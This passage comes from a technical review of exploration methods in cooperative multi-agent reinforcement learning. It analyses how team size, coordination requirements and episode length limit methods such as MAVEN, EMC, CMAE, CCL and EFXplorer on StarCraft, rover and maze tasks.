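If the team always needs three rovers at a point, adding rovers makes success by chance much more likely. The number of agents that must coordinate therefore matters more than team size. This may also explain why the private entropy bonus had some success with teams of 6, 8 and 10 that needed 3, 4 and 5 rovers respectively, but failed whenever the whole team was needed. Under the 10% assumption, success by chance is more likely in every setting where the bonus had some success than in any setting where it failed. Aydeniz and colleagues did not vary the team size while keeping the requirement fixed, so their results do not separate the effect of team size from that of the number of rovers required.

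### What else changes with team size

Larger teams often receive denser rewards. If each randomly acting unit hits an enemy on 5% of steps, a team of three hits an enemy on 14% of steps and a team of 27 on 75%. The larger team therefore gets its first feedback sooner, even though it has far more joint actions.

Maps with different team sizes can also differ in the enemy's relative strength. With the same settings on both maps, tuned QMIX won 90% of its battles with 5 Marines against 6 and 100% with 27 against 30. The enemy has 20% more units in the first battle and 11% more in the second, so the larger team is less outnumbered.

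Training lengths and game versions also differ between papers, which makes their results hard to combine. Qi and colleagues trained for about 1 million steps on most maps, a tenth as long as Mahajan and colleagues trained MAVEN. A fair test of scaling would use one map design, give every team the same relative strength and number of training steps, and vary team size separately from the number of agents that have to coordinate.

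### Episode length and plan length

A long episode does not always need a long joint plan. The table compares episode length with the time until the first reward that could guide the team and the number of steps before that reward on which the agents' choices have to match.

| Task | Steps per episode | First reward that guides the team | Steps on which choices must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Stalkers against a Spine Crawler, a defensive structure | up to 300 | first hit | 0 |
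| Four agents pushing a heavy package | up to 600 | first push that moves it | 1 |
| Rovers observing one point | 50 | end of the episode | 1 |
| Ten-step game | up to 10 | tenth step | 10 |

The ten-step game has the shortest episodes but the longest joint plan. In the rover task, each rover can find its own way to the point, and they only need to be there at the same time. They get no reward until the end of the episode, but they need to coordinate only once to earn it.

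The SVDE experiments show that long episodes alone don't seriously hinder epsilon-greedy exploration. The two Stalkers have up to 300 steps to beat the Spine Crawler, and VDN won 95% of these battles and QMIX 90%. On 3s_vs_5z, which allows 250 steps, VDN won 85% and QMIX 90%. On 5m_vs_6m, which allows only 70 steps, VDN won 19% and QMIX 5%, even though Qi and colleagues trained them for longer there. All three maps reward damage, so the agents get feedback before a battle ends.

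Longer episodes may be a bigger problem for MAVEN, because it tries only one value of its latent variable per episode. With battles of 250 steps, a million steps allow 4,000 battles, or 250 for each of the 16 values. In the SVDE experiments, MAVEN matched QMIX in the battle of three Marines against three, which is limited to 60 steps, but it won 38% of battles on 3s_vs_5z and 70% against the Spine Crawler, while QMIX won 90% on both. However, Zhao and colleagues found MAVEN slightly ahead on 3s_vs_5z and level with QMIX against the Spine Crawler, so this pattern may not be reliable.

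### Tests with longer tasks

Several experiments lengthened the task without adding agents. The most direct examples used mazes and rooms of different sizes, along with the caves of depth 3 and 4 on which MAVEN beat its baselines.

Enlarging MIR's three-agent maze from 8 to 16 squares a side left every method close to zero. This makes the paths about twice as long, but it also quadruples the number of squares to search. CMAE likewise stopped finding the reward when Qu and colleagues enlarged the rooms in Pass. The larger rooms made the switches harder to reach but did not lengthen the coordinated part of the plan, in which the agents hold the doors open for each other.

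The checkpoint maps in *When Intrinsic Motivation Fails* also vary task length, but backtracking seems to have hurt the lifelong novelty bonus more than extra checkpoints did.

The ten-step game would suit a test of plan length because its length m can take any value. Mahajan and colleagues ran it with m = 10. Two random agents would carry out the best plan about once in 1,000 episodes at m = 5 and about once in a trillion at m = 20. Runs at several lengths would show whether MAVEN can still learn the right plan as m grows.

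The discount factor also limits how far ahead a bonus can guide the agents. SVDE discounts the task's reward by a factor of 0.99 per step and the curiosity bonus by 0.95. A task reward 50 steps away therefore keeps 61% of its value, while a bonus that far away keeps only 8%. This keeps the agents from pursuing distant novelty, but it also means that curiosity gives them little reason to start exploring when new states are many steps away. Qi and colleagues did not test other discount factors.

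### What should limit a shared latent variable

Zheng and colleagues argue that MAVEN is inefficient in complex tasks because it still has to explore the space of joint behaviours through its latent variable. They did not measure this effect separately from MAVEN's other features.

Suppose each agent has to choose one of two roles, such as luring enemies away or attacking them. Four agents have 16 possible assignments of roles, so MAVEN's 16 values could cover them all. Eight agents have 256, and 27 have about 134 million. If the units are identical and it doesn't matter which one takes which role, there are only 28 ways to divide a team of 27 between the roles.

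MAVEN's diversity term may also become less useful in a large team. It reaches its maximum when the discriminator can identify the latent value from the team's behaviour, and one agent's behaviour can be enough for that. In a team of 27, one Marine could stand in a different place for each of the 16 values while the other 26 always did the same thing. The term would then reach its maximum even though the team had almost no variety of joint plans. No MAVEN experiment described here tests whether this happens.

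### What should limit a bonus based on novelty

EMC's bonus is the average of the agents' prediction errors, so when only one agent reaches an unfamiliar situation, its error is divided by the number of agents. The team receives a sixth of that error on corridor, which has six agents, and a twenty-seventh in the battle of 27 Marines. If all the agents reach unfamiliar situations together, the bonus does not shrink with team size.

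This limit follows from the formula, but the StarCraft results don't measure it, because Zheng and colleagues changed the weight along with the team size. They used a weight of 0.05 on corridor and 0.0001 on the 27-Marine map. For the same prediction error, a lone scout's weighted bonus was therefore 2,250 times smaller in the larger team, with a factor of 4.5 from averaging and a factor of 500 from the lower weight. They would have had to try larger weights on the 27-Marine map to test the effect of averaging.

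Raising the weight may not work, however, because too large a weight made the 27-Marine team's return collapse in Oh and colleagues' tests. Those tests used a different bonus from EMC's.

CMAE has to find the few state variables that matter, which gets harder as agents are added. Push-Box has six state variables with two agents and would have 56 with 27 agents, but only two describe the box in either case. If CMAE chose among single variables at random, it would pick one of the box's coordinates 33% of the time with two agents and 4% of the time with 27. Its preference for unevenly explored variables could raise the 4% to at most 9%. FIM's much stronger preference for such variables would reduce this problem. These percentages are calculated from CMAE's selection rule, and Liu and colleagues' sparse-reward tests had no more than three agents.

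EITI and EDTI have to estimate how each agent influences every other, which takes 702 terms for a team of 27, one for each ordered pair. Zheng and colleagues say EDTI does not scale partly because it has to estimate influence, but they did not test this. Wang and colleagues measured memory use with two agents and found that a small neural network reduced it greatly. Estimating influence between pairs may also miss cooperation that requires more than two agents. If moving a boulder takes three agents, agent 1's push affects agent 2 only when agent 3 pushes too. That rarely happens early in training, so the bonus for influence would be weak when the team needs it most.

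### Joint novelty in larger teams

CCL compares the team's situation with earlier ones in its memory, using 12 numbers for a team of three and 40 for a team of ten. If the memory held 1,000 situations spread evenly over all possible values, a cube around the current situation would have to cover 56% of each number's range to contain one of them on average with three agents, and 84% with ten. Even the nearest stored situation can then be very different from the current one. The counts for an agent's actual and previous observations would become nearly equal, and its bonus would depend little on where it had moved.

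Real observations are spread unevenly, so the loss may be much smaller. Aydeniz and colleagues did not measure how accurate the estimates were at different team sizes, but CCL still beat private entropy with ten rovers.

For EFXplorer, a bonus based on each agent's own state worked better than one based on the whole team's state or on each agent's observations. Son and colleagues attribute the weaker result for observations to the fact that they include teammates whose behaviour keeps changing. The advantage of private novelty seems to contradict CCL's results, but EFXplorer's tasks mostly had dense rewards that could supply the coordination, while a private bonus in the rover task had to produce it without any feedback.

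EFXplorer has a limit of its own, because all its agents change their policies at once. It estimates whether the new joint policy is better from data collected with the old one. Son and colleagues prove that the error in this estimate, without other approximations, is at most

4 A γ n δ / (1 − γ)

where A is the largest possible advantage or disadvantage of a joint action under the old policy, γ the discount factor, n the number of agents and δ the largest change in any agent's policy. To keep the same bound with ten agents as with two, each agent may change its policy only a fifth as much per update. Training could therefore slow down as the team grows. Since the formula gives only an upper limit, the actual error may grow more slowly. Son and colleagues suggest representing the relations between agents as a graph to support exploration in larger teams, and leave this to future work.
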